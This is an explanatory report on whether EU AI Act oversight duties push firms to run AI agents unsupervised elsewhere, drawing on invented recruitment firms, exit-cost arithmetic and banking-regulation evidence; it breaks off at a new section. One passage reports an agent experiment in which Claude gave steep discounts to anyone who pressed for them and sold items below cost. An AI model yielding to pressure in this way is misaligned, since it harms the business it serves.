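# Do oversight rules push autonomous AI agents into less-regulated settings?

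## Oversight rules for AI agents and the ways out of them

An oversight rule is a legal duty to have people monitor, approve or be able to halt what an AI system does. A prominent example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which legislators drafted before AI agents were widely used. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to act over many steps with limited human involvement. Companies now use agents to write software and run parts of their business, often without anyone checking each step.

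Every oversight rule covers some actors and activities and leaves out others. A firm that would rather not pay someone to watch its agent can comply anyway, stop using the agent, or move it to a setting the rule does not cover, where it can lawfully run as before. If enough firms move their agents, the total amount of unsupervised autonomy (agents acting without a person who reviews their actions and can stop them) may hardly change. There is little direct evidence on whether oversight rules for AI agents lower that total or mostly relocate it, partly because the main European duties do not apply yet.

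### What an agent does and what watching it costs

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) list what an agent adds to the language model behind a chatbot. An agent chooses its own means to the goal that a user sets, and changes them as new information comes in. It can use software tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making a payment. Reed and colleagues call an AI system fully autonomous when it both makes decisions and carries them out without human approval.

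Marlow Recruitment, an invented staffing agency in Dublin, receives 10,000 job applications a month, some for posts in Ireland and some for posts overseas. Its agent reads each application, ranks the candidates, invites the best to interview and rejects the rest. If a recruiter spent three minutes checking each decision, the checks would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. They would also delay decisions, since one made at midnight would wait until someone came to work. Twice as many applications would need twice as many hours of checking, while the agent would need only more computing time. Labour cost, speed and scale all give Marlow reasons to let the agent run without human checks.

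Oversight rules push agents into less-regulated settings only up to a point, because unsupervised agents make expensive mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later trial with improved models and better oversight tools went much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A sensible firm would therefore keep some human review even if no law required it. An oversight rule changes a firm's conduct, and gives it a reason to leave, only where the rule requires more than the firm would have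 chosen.

### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider (the party that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name) must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

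Deployers, who use the system professionally, have a matching duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

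Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", not human approval of every action. Two people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it only in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, and even there the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. So the 500 hours are probably near the upper end of what Marlow might face. One trained recruiter who watches a dashboard, samples the rejections and can stop the agent would cost far less. How much oversight is enough will depend heavily on technical standards, which are behind schedule.

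The duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

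Marlow's agent both ranks candidates and schedules interviews, but only the ranking makes it high-risk. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk, even where recruiters can override it. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because scheduling is a narrow procedural task. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Employment Spotlight*, reads the draft as meaning that human involvement alone does not change the classification, so a firm cannot count on leaving the high-risk class by adding a person to the process.

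These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same two dates and records the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026.

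Under the amending law, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The same exemption covers further units of the same type and model. Marlow could therefore buy its agent in November 2027 and keep running it without Article 14 oversight, as long as the design does not change significantly. Developers update agents often, so the exemption may not last long.

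As of December 2026, no firm has had to comply with Article 14, so any firm that has already rearranged its business because of the article did so in anticipation.

### Four responses to a rule

Lawyers and economists call the practice at issue "regulatory arbitrage", which means lawfully rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule, or none, applies while the substance of the activity stays the same. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the related word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. In one of their precedents, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. The resulting plants had similar qualities but did not count as "genetically modified".

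Arbitrage is only one way a firm can respond to oversight rules. Suppose it is 2028, the exemption for older systems has expired, and Article 14 covers Marlow's agent.

Marlow may comply and keep using the agent under supervision. It would use a version with a monitoring screen and a stop control, train two recruiters to operate both, and give the recruiters the authority and the hours to overrule the agent.

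Marlow may abandon the activity by switching the agent off and having its recruiters read applications themselves again. This counts as abandonment only if the agent's work does not reappear elsewhere. If Marlow's clients switch to a rival outside the perimeter whose agent ranks applicants without human supervision, the unsupervised activity has moved, even though Marlow has stopped.

That would be displacement, which means activity that continues outside the rule's reach because of the rule, whether the same firm moves it or another firm takes it up. Marlow could also cause it directly. The Act covers Marlow's overseas vacancies while the Dublin office handles them, because the deployer is there. Marlow could hand those vacancies to a sister company in the country where the jobs are, which has no oversight rule. The same agent would then rank and reject the same applicants without review,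 and nobody in the EU would use the results. Only this move is arbitrage in the strict sense, because the rival that gained in the previous case rearranged nothing, but a regulator who cares about total risk has to count both.

Marlow may also break the law. It could list a recruiter as the responsible overseer in its compliance file, give that person no training or time for the job, and let the agent run as before. The rules already cover this kind of unlawful evasion, so the remedy is better enforcement, and changing the scope of the rules would not help.

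Compliance and evasion are harder to tell apart than these cases suggest. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will eventually stop using their own judgment and approve whatever the AI suggests. A trained and authorised recruiter who approves 400 rankings an hour may satisfy an inspector, even though the agent is in effect still acting without review.

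### Five ways out

A firm in Marlow's position has five main routes across the perimeter.

- It can move to another jurisdiction, running the agent from or for a country without an oversight rule, although the AI Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.
- It can shift the agent into an uncovered sector or category, since the Act's strictest duties attach only to listed uses and products.
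- The work can pass to a small firm, where a rule exempts businesses below a certain size or, as the AI Act does with fines, treats them more gently.
- A company can confine the agent to internal use, running it in its own operations and supplying it to nobody, which may put it beyond rules written for products on the market; the Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.
- It can self-host an open-weight model, meaning that it downloads a model whose trained parameters are public and runs the agent on hardware it owns or rents, with no outside developer in a position to insist on oversight; the Act has a partial exemption for open-source systems as well.

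Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which they attribute to the law being new, and they supported many of their scenarios with precedents from other fields. Their work shows that there are ways out of the rules and that a cost-minded firm might use them, but it cannot show how many firms will.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate puts a number on displacement. It is the rise in the targeted activity outside the perimeter divided by the fall inside it. Take as the targeted activity the decisions that agents make each day without human review, and suppose that a new rule has these effects:

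- Inside the perimeter, unreviewed decisions fall from 1,000 to 400, a drop of 600.
- Outside it, they rise from 200 to 350, an increase of 150.
- The leakage rate is 150 ÷ 600, or 25%.

The total has fallen from 1,200 to 750. The net reduction equals the fall inside multiplied by one minus the leakage rate, here 600 × 0.75 = 450. At a leakage rate of zero, the whole fall is a real reduction, and at 100% the rule has only moved the activity. The rate can exceed 100%, for example if the firms that take over the work automate more of it than the original firms did.

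The calculation should count only the part of each change that the rule caused, because the use of agents is growing with or without regulation. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the growth to the rule. If unreviewed decisions outside the perimeter would have climbed from 200 to 300 anyway, the rule accounts for only 50 of the increase, and the leakage rate drops from 25% to about 8%.

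The other error has the opposite effect. If 100 of the 600 decisions that disappeared from the unreviewed count inside the perimeter still go unreviewed because their assigned overseer doesn't check them, the true fall there is 500. With the original increase of 150 outside, the leakage rate is 30%, and the total has dropped by 350 instead of 450.

The rate omits some information a legislator will want. It does not distinguish compliance from abandonment, though abandonment also loses whatever good the agent was doing. It also counts every decision equally, even though an unreviewed rejection for a summer job and an unreviewed payment of a million euros can do different amounts of harm.

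Nobody can measure how Article 14's duties affect AI agents once they are in force until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, any estimate has to rest on comparing firms' incentives when the duties apply and when they don't, and on what happened when other laws gave firms a similar choice.

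## Working out whether leaving the rule pays

A firm has a reason to leave when obeying the rule costs it more than getting out of its reach. With every amount in euros a year, the exit condition is:

C + Q > T + V + W + pS

The left side is the cost of staying under the rule. C is what the firm spends on compliance, such as reviewers' wages and paperwork, beyond what it would spend on oversight anyway. Q is the value lost because the agent acts more slowly or less often.

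The right side is the cost of leaving. T is the cost of moving, with one-off expenses spread over the years in which the firm expects to benefit. V is the profit the firm loses if leaving shuts it out of the regulated market, and W is the loss from worse tools or support. The last term is p, the chance of being caught, multiplied by S, the penalty. For a firm that believes it has left lawfully, p is the chance that an authority decides the rule still applies.

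### An invented example

Larkfield is an invented recruitment group in Dublin, about eight times the size of Marlow. Its agent makes one million decisions a year for clients inside and outside the EU. A reviewer costs €50 an hour and needs three minutes per decision. Documentation costs €100,000 a year. For now, Q, W and pS are zero.

Suppose a rule requires people to review 2% of the decisions. The 20,000 reviews take 1,000 hours and cost €50,000, so C is €150,000. If the rule requires review of every decision, the reviews take 50,000 hours and cost €2.5 million, so C is €2.6 million.

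The rule, like the AI Act, also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. To escape it, Larkfield would have to move the operation abroad and drop its EU clients. This would cost €1.7 million a year, made up of €0.2 million for the move and €1.5 million in lost profit from those clients. Larkfield would stay if the rule required review of 2% of decisions and leave if it required review of all of them. Leaving becomes cheaper than staying once the rule requires review of more than 64% of decisions.

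If all of Larkfield's clients were outside the EU, it could hand the work to a sister company abroad and keep every client, so V would be zero and leaving would cost only €0.2 million. The gain from escaping full review would rise from €0.9 million a year to €2.4 million. Under the 2% rule, staying would still be cheaper, but by only €50,000, and a modest delay to the agent's work could erase that difference. Leaving would pay once the rule required review of more than 4% of decisions.

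A firm can also split its work. If 60% of Larkfield's decisions are for clients outside the EU, it can move those and keep reviewing the other 400,000. Under the full-review rule it would then pay €0.1 million for documentation, €1 million for reviews and €0.2 million for the move. The total, €1.3 million, is less than the cost of either leaving entirely or complying in full. An analyst should therefore apply the condition to each activity separately, because a firm may stay in the EU for its valuable market and still move some of its agents elsewhere.

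The condition compares leaving only with complying. Larkfield would switch off the agent instead if it would lose less that way than by leaving. Not every firm that would gain by leaving does so, which is why observed leakage rates from other fields matter.

### Where the compliance-cost estimates come from

Yew and colleagues give cost as a reason why firms might try to avoid the AI Act. They cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and adds up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both figures. Both derive from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues did for the European Commission more than three years before the Act became law.

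For the 17% figure, Renda and colleagues imagined an average firm with an AI system worth €170,000. They priced the staff time, software and services needed to meet five requirements, which covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of €170,000, so the percentage is a yearly cost divided by a one-off value. They also assumed that the firm did none of this work already. After allowing for existing practice, they expected the cost to fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025.

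Human oversight accounts for only €7,764 of the total, and most of that pays for a tenth of a data scientist's working year. At the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues used, this covers 200 hours, enough for 4,000 three-minute reviews, or 0.4% of Larkfield's decisions. They acknowledged that the true cost depends on what regulators will consider meaningful oversight. If a rule requires people to review a large share of an agent's decisions, the 17% figure leaves out most of C.

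The €400,000 figure comes from a separate calculation about quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it develops and checks its products. That calculation rests largely on interviews with one expert at Philips about medical devices. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and have one product assessed, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The total for the first year would be between €264,400 and €401,450. For a firm with 50 employees, they estimated a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article critical of the Act, gives €320,000 to €600,000 as the initial cost for a firm of that size.

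Mueller publicized the figure in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, presenting "up to €400,000" as the cost to a typical small or mid-sized enterprise that deploys a high-risk system. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), pointing out that a firm bears the full cost only if it has no quality management system, and that only providers need one. Larkfield bought its agent, so it would not bear this cost directly, though its supplier might pass some of it on.

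Mueller defended counting the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought this was misleading, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Their objection is weaker for small firms, which Renda and colleagues found less likely to have one. Even for a firm that pays the whole cost, €400,000 is too high a value for C, because most of it is a one-off expense. Spread over five years, the top estimate comes to about €137,000 a year.

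### What a breach would cost

Under the AI Act as amended in 2026 (text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), providers and deployers of high-risk systems who breach their duties, including those on human oversight, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to banned practices such as social scoring.

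The ceiling depends on worldwide turnover, so S can be large even for a firm that sells little AI. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, gives the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. A fine of 3% of total revenue would be about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of its projected AI revenue.

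Suppose Larkfield counts as a medium-sized firm and has a turnover of €40 million. Its maximum fine is €1.2 million, so with a 5% chance of being caught, its expected penalty, pS, is at most €60,000. For a multinational with a turnover of €2 billion, the same chance gives an expected penalty of up to €3 million, which is more than the cost of full review in the example. Doubt about whether a way of leaving the rule is legal should therefore deter large firms much more than small ones.

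These are the maximum fines, and actual fines may be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the firm gained financially. They can also order a firm to withdraw a system from the market, which may cost more than the fine. A provider that classifies a system as not high-risk in order to escape the duties can also be fined.

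A firm may also stay and break the rule, which pays if C + Q exceeds pS. Under the full-review rule, Larkfield would save €2.6 million a year by ignoring its duties, more than twice its maximum fine. If authorities fined it no more than once a year, breaking the rule would pay even if it were always caught, though an order to withdraw the agent might change that. A very strict rule may therefore lead firms to fake oversight as well as to leave.

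### Displacement when nobody moves

Rivals already outside the perimeter pay no T and give up no V. The full-review rule adds €2.60 to the cost of each Larkfield decision, and the 2% rule adds 15 cents. An overseas agency that serves clients outside the EU can do the same work without that cost and charge less. As clients switch to it, its agent makes more unreviewed decisions and Larkfield's agent makes fewer decisions.

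How much business regulated companies lose to rivals depends on whether the rule also covers those rivals. Mueller predicted that foreign competitors would take market share from European businesses. But the AI Act also applies to companies based abroad, so those competitors face much the same duties within the EU.

Nagrath predicts that the effect will appear outside Europe. She argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they are major suppliers of AI in Europe, while Chinese firms, whose chatbots have 0.03% of the European chatbot market, can spend more on expanding in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Her prediction depends on compliance costs and fines being large enough to reduce what American firms invest elsewhere, since a cost that arises only on European sales gives a firm no reason to raise its prices in Africa.

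New firms can also shift activity by choosing unregulated uses from the start. Counts of departures will not include them. Renda and colleagues thought the cost of a quality management system could deter new entrants but would matter less to companies that had already invested. Some of their interviewees said they might avoid making regulated AI systems altogether.

### What makes an activity mobile

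An activity is more likely to leave, or to pass to an uncovered rival, if it has several of these features:

- Its customers are outside the perimeter, or will stay with the firm after it leaves.
- Staff can do the work remotely, without a local licence or premises.
- The firm can lawfully and cheaply transfer the data and software.
- Tools of similar quality are available outside.
- It consists of many low-value decisions, so that a few minutes of review can cost more than a decision earns.
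- Delay destroys much of its value, as in high-frequency trading.
- Clients have short contracts and can easily switch supplier.
- Authorities would struggle to see where an agent made a decision, or whether anyone checked it.

An agent that screens applications for overseas jobs has most of these features, but one that helps run equipment in an Irish hospital has few, because the patients, staff and machines are all in Ireland.

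### Estimating the quantities

To estimate C, an analyst can time reviewers on a sample of real decisions, multiply by the share the rule requires them to check, and subtract the checks the firm already makes. If the rule sets a level of reliability instead of a share, C depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At Larkfield's prices, those reviews would cost €980,000 and €740,000. The €240,000 difference is more than Larkfield's cost of moving.

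Existing checks can be substantial. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that human code review is no longer worth its cost, estimates that review takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. Other firms choose to check much less. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent-based system that decides routine cases automatically and uses a human reviewer only for the accounts where a false alarm would most harm a business. A rule requiring the same partial review would add almost nothing to C for that firm.

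Q is harder to estimate. A firm could run the agent with and without review for a few weeks and compare the value of the work done. The difference will not be proportional to the number of approval requests, because, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns, too many requests can make the reviews worse as well as slow the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approving each decision from monitoring for exceptions and from reviewing overall performance, and concludes that nobody can approve every action of an agent on a long task. If a rule required approval of every action, Q could equal the agent's whole value, and the firm would have to choose between leaving and not using the agent.

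To estimate T, the analyst needs quotes for staff, premises, contracts and data transfers. Figures for moving a company's legal seat are a poor substitute, because moving an agent's workload to an existing sister company could cost far less. For example, Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) reports that Langdock moved its legal headquarters to Germany, towards the EU's rules.

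V is the profit, not the revenue, from the customers that the firm would lose by leaving, and it should come from the firm's accounts, broken down by customer. V also depends on other governments, because if several large markets adopted the same oversight rule, a firm would have to give up all of them to escape it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure for groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their AI rules.

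Estimating W requires a trial of the same tasks with the tools available outside. To estimate p, the analyst can look at the number of inspectors, how easy it is to complain, and the records a firm must keep. The high-risk duties have no enforcement history yet, so a range is better than a single value, which would be a guess. It can also help to solve for the least certain quantity. Under the full-review rule, with T at €0.2 million and the other terms at zero, Larkfield stays only if leaving would cost it more than €2.4 million in profit. An analyst may be able to tell whether V is above or below that figure without knowing it exactly.

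Counting announced departures is a common mistake. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A count of announcements would include that decision, although withholding a product reduces what is available in the EU without by itself increasing activity elsewhere. The count would also leave out the rival that gained Larkfield's clients.

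Firms that threaten to leave may not do so. When appliedAI (2022), a German AI organisation, surveyed 113 EU start-ups while legislators were still negotiating the EU AI Act, 16% said they were considering either stopping AI development or relocating outside the EU. That is about 18 firms, and the figure does not separate those considering stopping from those considering relocating. The start-ups could say they were considering a move without committing to one, and they had an interest in a lighter law.

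Some companies that threaten to leave also ignore V. In its comments on the survey, the law firm Burges Salmon points out that the Act applies to systems on the EU market wherever the company is based. A start-up that moved abroad and kept its EU customers would pay for the move and still have to comply.

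## How far activity moved under financial regulation

Banks and traders have worked for decades under costly rules with known gaps, and regulators kept records of their behavior. Those records are a better guide to how far activity moves than firms' threats to leave, but only some of them yield a leakage rate. Many studies of finance report a market share or a direction of movement, which readers can easily mistake for a leakage rate.

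### UK banks and exempt foreign branches

The clearest measurement comes from *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014), a study of capital requirements and bank lending in Britain from 1998 to 2007. A capital requirement sets the minimum percentage of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, that the bank must fund with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. Capital generally costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a higher requirement makes lending more expensive for the bank.

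Most countries applied one minimum capital ratio, usually 8%, to every bank. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's regulator, set a separate minimum for each bank and changed it from time to time. These minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%.

The FSA's capital requirements covered 104 banks in the sample, 48 of them British-owned and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not cover 173 branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, whereas a branch is legally part of its foreign parent, so the parent's home regulator set its capital requirement. The branches lent to many of the same British industries as the 104 banks.

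Aiyar and colleagues first estimated the effect on lending by regulated banks. When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over that quarter and the next three. Loans that were already going bad are unlikely to explain both the higher requirements and the slower lending, because the FSA's reviews concentrated on banks' organisation, systems and reporting, and changes in loan write-offs explained only about 1% of the variation in requirements.

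They then examined the branches that were exempt from the FSA's requirements. For each branch, they built a comparison group of regulated banks, weighted towards the industries to which the branch lent. They isolated the change in that group's lending caused by changes in the FSA's requirements. When those changes reduced the group's lending by 1%, the branch's lending rose by about 3%.

A 3% rise at a branch is much less money than a 1% fall at a regulated bank, because the average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion and the average branch £630 million. The totals are:

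- Regulated banks: 104 × £9.5 billion = £988 billion, so a 1% fall is about £9.9 billion.
- Branches: 173 × £0.63 billion = £109 billion, so a 3% rise is about £3.3 billion.
- Leakage rate: 3.3 ÷ 9.9, or about 33%.

This is a leakage rate in the strict sense because the numerator and denominator both measure lending to British businesses and count only the change that the rule caused. For every £100 that regulated banks cut from their lending because of a tighter requirement, exempt branches lent about £33 more, so total lending fell by about £67.

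The one-third figure is approximate. Aiyar and colleagues' estimates with six sets of control variables correspond to leakage rates of 30% to 36%, before allowing for sampling error. They regard a third as a lower bound, because borrowers could also turn to lenders abroad or issue bonds. They also warn against applying the figure to other countries or later years, partly because foreign branches were growing. The FSA usually changed one bank's requirement at a time, which put that bank at a disadvantage against its regulated rivals, so a rule that applied to every bank at once might have reduced lending by less.

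A follow-up paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014), examined where the extra lending came from. Some foreign banking groups owned both a regulated subsidiary and an exempt branch in Britain, and could move loans from one to the other. Other exempt branches had no regulated sister company and could gain only by winning customers from rivals. Both kinds of branch lent more when capital requirements rose, but those with a regulated sister responded about twice as strongly. The paper found no sign that borrowers switched to bond or share markets.

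Forcing each foreign bank to choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not have stopped the leakage, because unrelated branches would still have taken customers. A regulator who watched only for firms moving their own business would have missed the leakage to unrelated branches.

### US mortgages and the 60% figure

In the United States, lenders that take no deposits made about 30% of new home loans in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Economists call these lenders "shadow banks", and most bank regulation does not apply to them. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate how much of this growth was due to regulation and how much to better technology, such as online applications.

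They used four changes that put more pressure on banks:

- After the 2008 financial crisis, banks had to build up more capital.
- New rules made it more expensive for banks to own mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee.
- Banks paid large settlements in lawsuits over mortgages from the crisis years. Of the lawsuits in the data, 98% were against traditional banks.
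- In 2011 the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and stricter agencies took over the lenders it had supervised.

Each change affected some counties more than others, depending on which banks were active there. Buchak and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing the growth of non-banks in heavily exposed counties with that in less exposed ones. A nationwide trend, such as a new preference for online applications, should have affected both groups.

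Non-banks gained more market share in counties where banks were under more pressure. Their share rose by an extra 3.4 percentage points in counties one standard deviation more exposed to the capital build-up. The equivalent figures were 2.0 points for lawsuits, 1.9 for servicing rights and 1.2 for the closure of the lenient regulator. The average gain was roughly 20 points. The timing also fits this pattern, as non-banks pulled ahead in 2011 in counties where the lenient regulator had supervised many lenders, and in 2013, when the servicing rule became final, in counties where banks relied on servicing rights.

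These comparisons cannot measure the total national effect, because even the least exposed counties faced some regulatory pressure. To estimate it, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, conventional non-banks and online lenders compete for borrowers. In the model, non-banks gained about 12 percentage points of market share when regulation tightened and technology stayed at its 2008 level, and about 6 points when technology improved and regulation stayed fixed. Non-banks actually gained about 20 points, so regulation accounts for about 60% of the gain and technology for about 30%.

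In the model, Buchak and colleagues measure regulation indirectly. They infer the burden on banks from the loss of business that prices and service quality cannot explain, and they assume that the quality difference between banks and conventional non-banks stayed constant. If banks became more cautious after the crisis for reasons unrelated to regulation, the estimated burden would include that effect. The 60% figure is therefore less secure than the county comparisons, which depend on differences in exposure that the researchers could measure.

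The 60% is the share of non-banks' growth that regulation explains. Even if it is exactly right, it is not a leakage rate, because market shares don't show how much lending banks gave up or how much of it non-banks replaced. In the invented market below, banks start with 70 loans and non-banks with 30, and a rule makes banks cut their lending to 50.

| | Bank loans | Non-bank loans | Total | Non-bank share | Leakage rate |
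|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% | – |
| Non-banks do nothing | 50 | 30 | 80 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Non-banks replace half | 50 | 40 | 90 | 44% | 50% |
| Non-banks replace everything | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 100% |

The non-bank share of lending rises in every case, even when no lending has moved from banks to non-banks. Similarly, a growing share of AI agents outside the EU would not prove that an EU oversight rule had caused any to move there.

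In the American case, non-bank lending grew faster in the more exposed counties, and Buchak and colleagues conclude that non-banks partly filled the gaps that banks left. This suggests a leakage rate between zero and 100%, but the study does not estimate it.

### Where non-banks could not replace banks

Non-banks replaced banks in only part of the mortgage market. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, compared "conforming" mortgages with "jumbo" mortgages. A lender can easily sell a conforming loan because government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae buy loans up to a size limit. A jumbo loan exceeds that limit, so the lender usually has to keep it until the borrower repays. Banks can fund jumbo loans with deposits, but non-banks have no deposits and depend on selling the loans they make.

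Between 2008 and 2017, non-banks gained about 30 percentage points of the conforming mortgage market, while banks kept around 80% or more of the jumbo market, where loans exceed the conforming size limit. Banks' share jumps by 30 percentage points exactly at that limit. Borrowers just above and just below it are much alike, so the jump most likely comes from a difference in whether lenders can sell the loans.

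Banks also adapted without leaving the market. In a simulation, Buchak and colleagues raised banks' capital requirement to 9%. The loans that banks made and kept fell by 88%, but total bank lending fell by only 25%, because banks switched to loans they could sell. Non-banks made some of the loans that banks no longer made, so total mortgage lending fell by only 10%.

In this simulation, the leakage rate, or the share of banks' lost lending that non-banks replaced, depends on banks' initial market share. If banks made 60% of all loans, a 25% cut in their lending would by itself have shrunk the market by 15%. The market shrank by only 10%, so non-banks replaced a third of the lost lending. If banks started with 50%, the leakage rate would be 20%. Both figures come from a model, but they are close to what Aiyar and colleagues measured in Britain.

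The regulator's goal matters more than the exact rate. The simulated rule worked very well at getting banks to hold fewer risky loans, but it did little to reduce mortgage lending. Much of the risk on the loans that banks stopped keeping passed to the government-sponsored buyers, and so partly to taxpayers.

### Corporate loans, and risk that came back

A similar shift took place in leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. In 2013, three US regulators issued guidance on how much debt was acceptable. According to *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), the guidance kept banks such as JPMorgan and Bank of America out of the riskiest deals, and non-banks took them on instead. By 2017, four non-banks, including KKR and Nomura, had more than 10% of the market. New leveraged lending reached a record $1.03 trillion that year, over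 40% more than in 2013.

That growth gives no leakage rate, because leveraged lending might have grown even faster without the guidance.

Some of the risk then returned to the banks. In *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos found that the guidance reduced leveraged lending by the large banks that supervisors watched most closely. But the non-banks that took over the business also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund these loans. If a non-bank's loans went bad, the banks that had lent to it could lose money too.

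An oversight rule for agents could fail in the same way. Suppose a rule would require human review of the payments a bank's agent approves, so the bank stops using the agent and hires a contractor the rule doesn't cover, whose own agent does the same job. The bank no longer runs an unsupervised agent, but a mistaken payment still comes out of its customers' accounts.

Growth rates can also mislead, because a large percentage rise in business outside the regulatory perimeter can replace very little of what was lost inside it if that business started small. Seru describes research by Tang on an accounting change that took effect for American banks in 2011. It brought more than $600 billion of assets back onto their books, and banks became stricter about personal loans. In the counties where this affected banks most, the value of applications to the online lender LendingClub rose by 39%, but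 the increase came to only $1,108 per thousand inhabitants.

Figures for the whole non-bank sector are even harder to interpret. Seru puts the sector's EU assets at €42.3 trillion at the end of 2017, up from €26 trillion a decade earlier. Investment funds held about a third of that. The total includes much money that no bank would have lent, so it does not measure how much activity regulation displaced.

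### Bank money that crossed borders

Banks also respond to differences between countries' rules. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tracked the loans and investments of banks from 26 countries in 120 others from 1996 to 2007, and matched them with surveys of each country's banking rules. Money tended to flow from countries with strict rules to countries with lighter ones. This held for capital requirements, limits on what banks may do, and the powers of supervisors.

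Light rules attracted considerably more money to countries that were rich and protected property and creditors well. Alone, they did not attract much. Banks wanted fewer restrictions, but they also wanted courts that would help them recover their loans. In the exit condition, the loss from poor courts is part of W, the loss from worse support outside the perimeter.

Houston and colleagues measured how fast banks' foreign holdings grew but did not match that growth to a fall in the same activity at home, so their study gives the direction of the flow without a leakage rate. Governments may also change their rules in response to flows of money, which would reverse cause and effect. The pattern held up under several statistical methods used to allow for this.

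Bank takeovers went in the same direction. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 deals in which a bank bought control of one in another country, and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. In a later summary, Karolyi wrote that not all regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern. A buyer from a strict country might, for instance, bring better practices, so a count of cross-border moves does not show whether they did harm.

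### Sweden's tax on share trading

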